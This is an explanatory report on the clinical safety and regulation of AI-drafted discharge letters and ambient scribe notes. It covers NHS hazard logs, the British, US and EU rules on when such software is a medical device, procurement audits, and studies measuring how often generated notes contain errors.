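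Suppose the doctor notices the INR of 3.4, changes the warfarin sentence from 5 mg to 3.5 mg and signs, but the coded entry still has 5 mg. Under CDA, the narrative is the complete authenticated content of a section, so she signed for 3.5 mg. The GP's software may still import the entry and put 5 mg on the medicine list.

The CDA rules were unclear about whether the doctor's authentication covers the coded entries. A working note from HL7 points out that another passage extends the legal authenticator's role to the whole document, which would include the entries, and proposes limiting it to the narrative. That would settle what the doctor is responsible for, but software could still act on a code she never approved. She may not even have had the chance to see the code, because when a hospital converts a local letter to CDA for sending, she authenticates the local letter.

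The safest design is to store the dose once and produce both the sentence and the entry from it, so that a change to one changes the other. This is easy for a rule-based generator. With a language model, the codes often come from a later step that reads the finished text, so the program should repeat that step after every edit and show the doctor the result.

### DCB0129 and DCB0160

A hospital needs more than a list of requirements to decide whether a particular program is safe enough to use. England has two standards for that decision, which apply to digital products in the NHS whether or not they are legally medical devices. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

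Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in risk management, and goes through the same steps. The team identifies *hazards*, ways the product could harm patients. It rates how severe and how likely the harm is, adds controls and rates the hazard again. The team records all this in a *hazard log*. A *safety case* then sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, the log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

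Two standards are necessary because the manufacturer and the hospital each lack information the other has. The manufacturer knows how the program selects results, for example, but only the hospital knows that its laboratory releases them late. Manufacturers therefore leave some hazards for the hospital to control. *Transfers of care clinical safety case report*, the safety case for the discharge summary standard, includes a section on hazards that the standard's developers transferred to whoever implements it.

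The two standards are less binding than their wording suggests, because health and care bodies must only "have regard to" them, not comply with them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow NHS England to make future versions binding, including on IT suppliers. NHS England also accepts that the current versions don't adequately address AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and participants consistently said the means of enforcing them were insufficient. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, but NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), the DCB0129 standard, is still the active version.

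### A hazard-log entry for the missing INR check

The team rates each hazard on a five-by-five matrix, with severity in the columns and likelihood in the rows. This matrix comes from the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
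| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the team must reduce them. A 3 is undesirable and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. "Major" includes the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, and "Catastrophic" means the same for several.

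This invented entry covers a language model that drafts the whole letter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The discharge letter omits the INR check for a patient on warfarin who has recently started amiodarone. |
| Causes | The model leaves the request out. The record mentions warfarin only in free text. The doctor deletes the request while shortening the letter. |
| Possible harm | The GP tests at the usual interval, the INR rises unnoticed, and the patient has a fatal or disabling bleed. |
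| Existing controls | An alert when a ward doctor first prescribes amiodarone, which the GP never sees. Routine INR tests. |
| Initial rating | Major, Medium: **3** |
| New controls, manufacturer | A rule inserts the request, separately from the language model. If the rule can't run, the letter prints "Interaction check not completed". The doctor can't sign until the letter has a test date and the name of whoever will arrange it. |
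| New controls, hospital | A pharmacist confirms the coded medicine list before discharge. Staff run test patients after every software or drug-code update. Staff audit the letters of all patients on both drugs each month. |
| Residual rating | Major, Very low: **2** |
| Owner | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| Status | Open until the first audits support the residual rating; review after every update |

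The severity doesn't change, because the controls make a bleed less likely but no less serious. The initial likelihood is a judgement. "Medium" means only that the harm is possible. In the Swedish study, 5.5% of patients had an INR above 4.0 in the third week, and most people with a high INR don't have a serious bleed, so a team could argue for "Low". The matrix gives a rating of 3 in either case, so a control that moves the hazard from Medium to Low doesn't change its rating.

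The residual rating falls to 2 only if the likelihood is "Very low", meaning negligible or nearly negligible, and the hospital needs evidence for that. If staff audited 300 letters and found no missing request, the true rate of omission could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Multiplying that by 5.5% gives roughly one patient in 1,800 with both a missing request and an INR above 4.0. The real figure would probably be higher, because many of the Swedish patients were having INR tests and adjusting their doses, but the estimate is still a reasonable basis for "Very low". Without the audit, the residual rating should be 3.

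The inserted rule also creates a hazard. If a code change silently disabled it, as happened to the amiodarone alert in Boston, every patient on both drugs would get a letter without the request. Several could die, so the severity is Catastrophic, and the rating is 3 even if the likelihood is "Very low". This hazard needs a separate entry, and the monthly audit matters most for it.

Teams may also mean different things by "before controls". NHS England's log template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that people interpret these columns in many ways. One team might count the GP's routine INR tests in the initial rating, as the entry above does, and another might ignore them. Two hospitals can't compare ratings unless each log states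 whether its initial ratings count existing controls.

### Where the requirements conflict

A letter should be complete but also brief, because a GP may miss the INR request in four pages. The PRSB standard partly addresses this by ranking its headings and asking for a brief clinical summary, and the GMC asks doctors to keep the level of detail proportionate. But ranking the headings doesn't show which facts under them matter most. The patient's INR and an unremarkable urine test both belong under the optional results heading, though only the INR changes what the GP does next. A sensible rule is to include a fact if leaving it out could change the reader's decision, and to put requests to the GP in the actions section, near the top.

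Faithfulness can conflict with other people's privacy. If a patient mentions during a recorded consultation that her brother drinks heavily, an accurate transcript will include it. As with handwritten notes, the clinician decides whether it belongs in the note and removes it during review if it doesn't, so a fact missing from a scribe's note isn't always an omission error.

Traceability conflicts with the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. Once a clinician has signed an AI scribe's summary, NHS England's information governance guidance allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript. After that, nobody can check whether the patient said "two hours" or "two days". The guidance lets the organisation keep them if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy, so a hospital that plans to audit its scribe can keep a sample. The hospital has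 to decide this before the first appointment, because NHS England's suggested wording for patients includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes.

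## What regulators and buyers require of suppliers

DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to every digital product in the NHS. Medical-device law covers fewer products but requires more of their manufacturers, who must register each device, assign it a risk class, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a guide for suppliers by the law firm Bird & Bird. Whether software that writes clinical documents counts as a device depends largely on whether it only records a patient's care or also helps to guide it.

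### Nine examples from the British regulator

Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators judge that intention from the labelling, instructions and advertising. On 29 July 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, applied this definition to AI scribes and related products in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which gives nine examples.

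| Example | What the product does | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation for review | No |
| 3 | Turns a transcript or summary into structured data, such as a medicines list, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that somebody said aloud | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter for review, from the patient record or a consultation | No |
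| 6 | Summarises a consultation and offers "generated insights", such as possible diagnoses and treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Works exactly like example 2, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| 8 | Files transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

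In the five products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output, and the software adds no clinical conclusions of its own. The coding tool in example 4 may offer the code for atrial fibrillation if the doctor says "atrial fibrillation", but it must not infer the diagnosis from mentions of an irregular pulse and a blood thinner.

Example 7 is the oddest because a company could turn its scribe into a medical device by adding one sentence to its website, without changing any code. A disclaimer, however, doesn't stop a product from being a device. In example 6, the manufacturer describes the product as purely administrative and warns users that the insights don't replace normal diagnosis, but it is still a device because the manufacturer built and advertised a feature that suggests diagnoses.

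The software in Example 8 both files unchecked text and orders tests, so the example doesn't show whether the filing alone would be enough. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, concludes that it probably would be, because unsupervised software is hard to describe as clerical help. By the same reasoning, a program that sent discharge letters to GPs without sign-off would be at risk.

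Devices then fall into risk classes. Software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, belongs in class IIa, and an outside body has to certify it. Most other software is class I, which needs no outside certificate.

### When the letter gives advice

The example patient's letter is closest to example 5, the discharge letter drafted for review. That product falls outside medical device law only if the manufacturer does not intend it to derive or recommend anything new that would affect a clinical decision. Her letter asks the GP to test her INR and to expect to reduce her warfarin. The program is summarising if it copies that plan from the cardiologist's notes, but if it works out the plan from her two prescriptions and an encoded rule, it is making a recommendation and the manufacturer probably has a medical device.

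So a document generator that applies medical knowledge is more likely to be regulated than one that only summarizes the record. This is reasonable, because one wrong entry in a drug database can put the same bad advice into thousands of letters. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to remove the rule that inserts the INR request, and for this patient the program is more dangerous without that rule, so hospitals shouldn't assume that software is low risk because it isn't classed as a medical device.

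Software that only supplies reference material may fall outside the definition, because the professional who reads it still relies on her own knowledge. A program that displayed the hospital's warfarin guideline beside the draft would probably fall outside it. Choosing the page on amiodarone because both drugs are on the patient's medicine list looks much like example 4, which matches spoken terms to codes. Calculating a new dose of 3.5 mg from the patient's INR clearly goes further. The sentence "Amiodarone raises the level of warfarin in the blood" falls somewhere between, and none of the nine examples settles whether it counts as reference material.

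Example 3 suggests another design. The MHRA allows reminders about data that may be missing, so a template could include a "Next INR test" field for everyone on warfarin and leave the doctor to complete it. The program would prevent the omission without giving advice, but it would not help a doctor who had forgotten the interaction and typed "three months".

These are all interpretations of guidance on voice products. The same legal definition of a device applies to a program that writes only from the patient record, but the MHRA's general guidance on software applies to it more directly.

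### Objections to the guidance

NHS England previously set a different threshold for what counts as a medical device. In version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, it treated plain transcription as probably not a device, but described summarising with generative AI as "high functionality" that "likely would qualify". NHS England has since removed that explanation.

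The Royal College of Physicians still holds something close to the earlier view. It argues that a scribe must decide what is important enough to include, and that these decisions can influence a doctor's own even when the software recommends nothing. Scribes' notes often omit information, which supports this argument. A GP who reads a letter that omits the INR request may act just as she would after reading "test at the usual interval".

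The college also objects that similar products could get different treatment because of their marketing, as happens in examples 2 and 7. It expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals, and warns that failures now could lead to harsher rules later. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, some doctors and patient advocates share the concern, arguing that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. They also worry that scribes discard some of the recorded sound before transcribing it. A month after the guidance appeared, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Healthwatch England's findings about these errors.

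The MHRA holds that a document can be clinically useful without its software having a medical purpose, and compares such software to a program that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. In a joint letter to the NHS, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the MHRA and NHS England make users responsible for checking output. They ask boards to provide training and incident reporting, and to review any new feature that might turn a product into a medical device. Contracts should also let the hospital check performance when the supplier updates its AI model.

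techUK, a trade association for technology companies, replies in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that treating scribes as medical devices was always a cautious, interim position and that most scribes are administrative tools. It adds that NHS buyers can still insist on device status. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), a GP who is also a clinical director at the scribe company Heidi argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Both have a commercial interest in lighter regulation, though training would be useful under any rules.

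The old position gave limited protection. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribe products on the market in November 2025. Only nine claimed to be class I devices, and the researchers could find only six of those on the MHRA's register. Class I involves no outside certification, so even a registered scribe had not necessarily passed an independent test of its notes.

The larger loss is probably monitoring after sale. A doctor who corrects a wrong drug name sees one mistake, but a manufacturer that has to collect reports could notice the same mistake in 40 hospitals. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risks of invented content and misuse through design, and to use warnings only as a last resort. However, Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so this expectation may apply to an ordinary scribe only through DCB0129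 or a hospital's contract.

The rules may change again. The recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and the government has accepted all 44, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. They include monitoring AI medical devices for as long as they are in use. Under the current definition of a medical device, that would not cover a scribe that only summarises.

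### The American test

US law sets out more explicitly when software that gives medical advice can avoid regulation. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the regulator explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not process medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
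2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, diagnoses or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The program behind the example letter could meet the first three criteria. The patient's INR of 3.4 is a single laboratory result, which the FDA treats as medical information, and the advice goes to doctors. The FDA's examples of software that can avoid device status include notices of drug interactions and a tool that gathers medicines and follow-up instructions for a professional preparing discharge papers. The INR advice may therefore not make the program a device in the United States, though it probably does in Britain.

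The outcome then depends on the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what the product is for, what data it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. The doctor should also see the relevant facts about the patient and be told which are missing. For the INR request, a sufficient note on her screen might be "Active prescriptions: warfarin 5 mg, amiodarone 200 mg. Latest INR 3.4, 17 November. Source: hospital anticoagulation guideline, reviewed March 2026."

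In a public session in March 2026, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software based on a language model may meet this criterion if it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This favours systems that show a dated source over those that rely on what the model learned in training. But the software only has to make review possible, and a doctor with 20 letters to sign may never open the source.

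Urgency also affects whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to think. Software that points out low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can fall outside device regulation, but software that detects probable digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. A request for a blood test next week falls in the same category as the potassium warning.

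The January 2026 guidance also relaxed the treatment of software that offers only one option. A specific instruction still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A recommendation for an early INR test for this patient would probably qualify, but "Reduce warfarin to 3.5 mg" probably would not, because the published dose cuts vary widely.

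Recommendations to patients are different because software that makes them fails the third criterion. The table compares some versions of the advice by analogy with the two regulators' examples. Neither regulator has ruled on these cases.

| What the program adds | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The cardiologist's own INR plan, copied from the notes | Not a device | Probably not a device |
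| "Test INR within 7 days", worked out from her prescriptions, with the source shown | Probably a device | Probably not a device |
| "Reduce warfarin to 3.5 mg", worked out from her INR | Device | Probably a device |
| Its own dose advice, sent straight to the patient | Device | Device |

FDA guidance is not binding. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It plans to draft guidance on the subject over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

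Some states regulate the documents themselves. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers to label messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI wrote, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use.

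### The European Union

The EU has no definitive guidance on whether a scribe is a medical device, according to Bristows, although Norway's regulator has reportedly referred the question to the EU's committee on borderline products. EU device law also applies in Northern Ireland, so a scribe could be classed as a device there but not in Great Britain.

Software that counts as a device usually falls into a higher class under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation than under British law. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A bad decision about warfarin can kill, so the manufacturer of a program that recommends doses might have to justify a class lower than III. In Britain the same program could be class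 I if it did not contribute to diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess it, which for most software means class IIa or above. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

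### The NHS supplier registry

Most scribes in Britain fall outside device law, so more depends on the buyer. NHS England runs a registry of scribe suppliers, which listed 19 when it opened in January 2026, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). By 8 October it listed 30, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

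NHS England's procurement notice *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) lists the entry requirements. A supplier needed a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital technology, class I registration, evidence of benefit in the NHS (a case study was enough), and a document on its model's accuracy, limits and bias. It also had to submit recorded demonstrations of up to three minutes for each capability.

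NHS England's purchasing team checks that the submission is complete and gives feedback on the videos. The notice includes neither a common set of recordings for every scribe to transcribe nor a pass mark for accuracy. Because the supplier makes its own videos, they show that the product can work but not how often it fails. The registry is useful for collecting documents in one place, but NHS England leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

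NHS England edited its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, on the day the MHRA published its guidance. The list of what suppliers must demonstrate no longer includes class I registration or evidence of monitoring after sale, but the opening description still includes the line that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Bird & Bird describes registration as necessary "where applicable", which fits the new guidance better.

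### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested the notes before approving 20 AI scribe suppliers but gave the results too little weight.

In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met the mandatory requirements, which included producing comprehensive notes. In the second stage, each supplier received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

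Across two tests, the scribes of all 20 approved suppliers made errors in their notes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added content that was not in the recordings, such as "no masses found" or a plan to order blood tests. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one test, and six did so in both.

These figures do not show how often the products make mistakes in practice. The test used only two recordings, the same for every supplier, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for most of the 12 drug errors. The test also took place before the approved list came into use in April 2025, so current versions may be better. On the other hand, suppliers produced the notes unsupervised on their own premises. They had to declare the notes unedited, but the auditor pointed out that they could have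 run a recording several times. The errors remained even though suppliers could have picked their best attempt.

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the second stage.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
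| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion. The average approved supplier scored 405, including 12 for the accuracy of its notes, so it would still have passed with 393 if it had scored zero for accuracy. Having an Ontario office and local partners counted for nearly eight times as much as accuracy.

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these subjects enough weight. That argument is weak for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on the suppliers' own declarations. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, but cited only security and privacy as the reason. It also said it would consider live demonstrations.

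The security evidence had similar gaps. Eleven of the 20 suppliers provided no outside audit report or security certificate, and five provided no assessment of threats and privacy risks. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on unverified claims was a more important finding than the invented content. The two findings are linked, because a buyer who accepts suppliers' claims without checking them will miss invented content as well as security gaps.

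The auditor contrasted Ontario with England, where NHS guidance told organisations to use only scribes registered as class I devices. England dropped that general requirement 11 weeks later.

Ontario's doctors are supposed to check each note, but the approved scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended a compulsory confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore with suppliers whether future contracts could include one.

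## How often generated notes are wrong

Ontario's two recordings revealed serious errors but were too few to show how often scribes make them. Larger studies report very different rates. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in generated notes, while Biro and colleagues found errors in 70% of notes. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how strictly they judged it.

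### An audit of three scribes

The most detailed count comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes, called A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with deliberate traps for the software. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes from each, using different templates. The audit produced 565 notes.

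A language model, Claude Opus 5, then compared every note with its transcript 12 times. In each of 11 passes, it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the other it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check.

Next, two models from different companies, Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidates. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten.

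Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one upheld error. The count of 618 includes duplicates, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 separate mistakes.

Scribe A made an error in 21.3% of its notes, B in 40.4% and C in 42.3%. The products can't be ranked on these figures, because A received text and the others had to recognise speech. Of the notes from the UK consultations, 43.4% had an error, compared with 18.3% from the consultations with traps, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate. A clinic whose patients resemble the UK group might see a higher rate than 31.3%.

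The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, so they benefit if buyers worry about scribe errors. But they didn't use or test any Composo product, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts. They withheld the notes because of the suppliers' terms, so nobody else can check the error rate for a particular product.

### The main kinds of error

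The table shows the largest groups. The estimates of distinct errors remove duplicates within each note.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | About 47 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | About 49 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
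| Missing diagnosis | 53 | About 32 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice but no diagnosis |
| Plan or option recorded as done | 46 | Not estimated | The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing, and the note recorded it as done |
| Invented date | 44 | About 20 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | About 13 | A note of a telephone call included examination findings |

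The patient with the invented aspirin allergy had chest pain. If the cause was a heart attack, a doctor who believed the note might have withheld aspirin that the patient needed. Other medicine errors were harder to spot. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain.

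In one of the telephone consultations, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone reading it later would think a clinician had seen the rash, and might be less likely to examine it.

Recording the heart tracing as done is the same kind of error as telling the example patient's GP "We checked her thyroid function" when the result was still outstanding. The scribes also recorded options as decisions. When one doctor offered a patient a choice of two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescribed.

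All 53 missing diagnoses came from scribe A, and they occurred with both of its templates. That suggests a fault in how the product lays out its notes, which its supplier might fix with one change. Most other kinds of error appeared in at least two products.

A smaller group of errors didn't fit any of the categories that earlier studies used. A doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately corrected herself and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. The scribes hadn't invented the splint, but they had missed the correction. All 11 findings came from this one consultation, so they don't show how common the problem is.

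### Errors a patient record could have prevented

None of the scribes had access to a patient record. A product connected to one would usually have the patient's name and sex, and could work out a date from "yesterday". Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate, which was 27.3% without the invented identities and 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%) without the invented dates as well. The fall is small because only 37 of the 177 notes had no other kind of error.

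They warn that 24.8% isn't the rate to expect from a connected scribe. A medicines list in the record would probably prevent some of the drug errors too. But a record can also introduce errors, such as the old INR result in the example letter. The recalculation also reversed the order of scribes B and C, which is another reason not to rank them.

### The clinicians' blind checks

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. One, a physician who had designed the audit, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings and rejected one because the transcript was too unclear. The other, who had no other part in the study, agreed with all 12 findings in a separate sample.

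Both samples also included candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important. The clinicians judged all 13 of these to be real errors. Either the panel was rejecting real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. The results fit both explanations, because the two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items.

The difference matters because the panel rated 2,014 candidates as highly important and rejected 1,697 of them. If most of the rejected ones were real, far more than one note in three had an important error. The panel did better in another check, in which the physician reviewed ten omissions it had rejected, agreed with eight of the rejections and couldn't judge the other two.

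### How the reviewer's instruction changes the count

To measure the effect of strictness, the researchers took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Opus 5 review them again. Only the instruction changed, while the model, evidence and settings stayed the same. The strict instruction was to reject any candidate that the model could reasonably refute or was unsure about. The lenient instruction was to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before filing the note, even if it was minor or arguable.

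| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore had an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on a few sentences in the prompt. GPT-5.5 also flagged twice as many notes as Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. The lenient review upheld every candidate that the panel had upheld, so the two standards differed only on the additional candidates.

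Neither figure is the true error rate, because the lenient one includes problems that wouldn't affect anyone's care and the strict one leaves out any error that someone could find a way to excuse. A more useful number for a hospital deciding whether a scribe is safe would be the share of notes with an error that could change treatment, as judged by clinicians who also see notes without errors, but this audit doesn't provide it.

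Under strict review, errors are also more likely to be upheld if a reviewer can check them in the text. The panel upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors involving wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those involving invented content, but only 6.1% of the omissions. To call something an omission, a reviewer must judge what the note should contain, whereas a dose is either right or wrong. Verdicts on misplaced text depended most on the instruction. In the sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

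The panel rejected other reported omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the case for ten in a sample of 40 rejections. By that rule, a request for an INR test in the middle of a paragraph about an old chest infection would count as present, even if the GP never saw it.

This helps to explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 83% and 54% for the two products that Biro and colleagues tested. Their human reviewers judged for themselves what a note should include. But strictness can't explain everything, because the same reviewers using the same method found a 29-point difference between those two products.

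Companies that sell scribes have found similar effects. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which a supplier's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the supplier's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. If one supplier reports 6% and another reports 24%, the difference may come from how they counted errors, so a buyer needs to ask each supplier how it counted.

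A hospital could also run the published audit on its own consultations. The model fees for all 565 notes were about $530. However, the sample of 115 notes put the error rate between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of simulated consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Across 18 experiments with 25 notes each, 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) had content that the transcript contradicted or didn't support. The notes also left out relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

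These percentages sound reassuring, but a doctor signs a whole note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of an error and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note has at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

So a rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean an error in more than a third of notes. The doctors classed 84 of the 191 errors as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. By the same calculation, about 18% of notes could contain a major error. The 450 notes also had 1,712 omissions, an average of nearly four per note, and about one in six was major.

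Errors aren't independent, because a poor recording or a confusing consultation can cause several at once. In the simulated visits studied by Biro and colleagues, notes averaged 2.9 errors each. If these had fallen at random, only about 6% of the notes would have had none, but 30% had none. The true share of Asgari and colleagues' notes with at least one error is therefore probably below 36%. This figure is close to the 31.3% from the August audit only by coincidence, because the 36% includes trivial errors and excludes omissions.

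The 1.47% is an average over good and bad versions of the software, so it doesn't describe any single product either, and the experiments also included one set of notes written by clinicians. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes had 54 of the 191 errors. One of the best versions had only three errors in 25 notes and no major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product, and they developed some of these versions to improve it.

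In a study by Biro and colleagues, junior doctors found 127 errors in 44 drafts written by AI scribes. The drafts were based on scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the doctor's while a scribe listened. Because the junior doctors had just read the conversation aloud, they were better placed than most clinicians to notice omissions.

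*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which doctors rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes on real patients. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that the AI scribe had wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3%, an error risked serious harm if left uncorrected.

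One of the errors rated most severe was a statement that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin. "Continue warfarin 5 mg daily" in the example letter is the same kind of mistake, and it is easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary entry.

The Davis figures are probably too low. The doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, by which time they might have forgotten details it left out. They had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer drafts than the project asked for. They also judged severity for themselves. One doctor gave the lowest severity rating to a draft that included advice about substance abuse nobody had given, although a false entry like that could stay in a patient's record for years.

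| Study | Notes | Who looked for errors | Errors per note | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict | 565 | Panel of AI models | 1.1, including duplicates | 31% |
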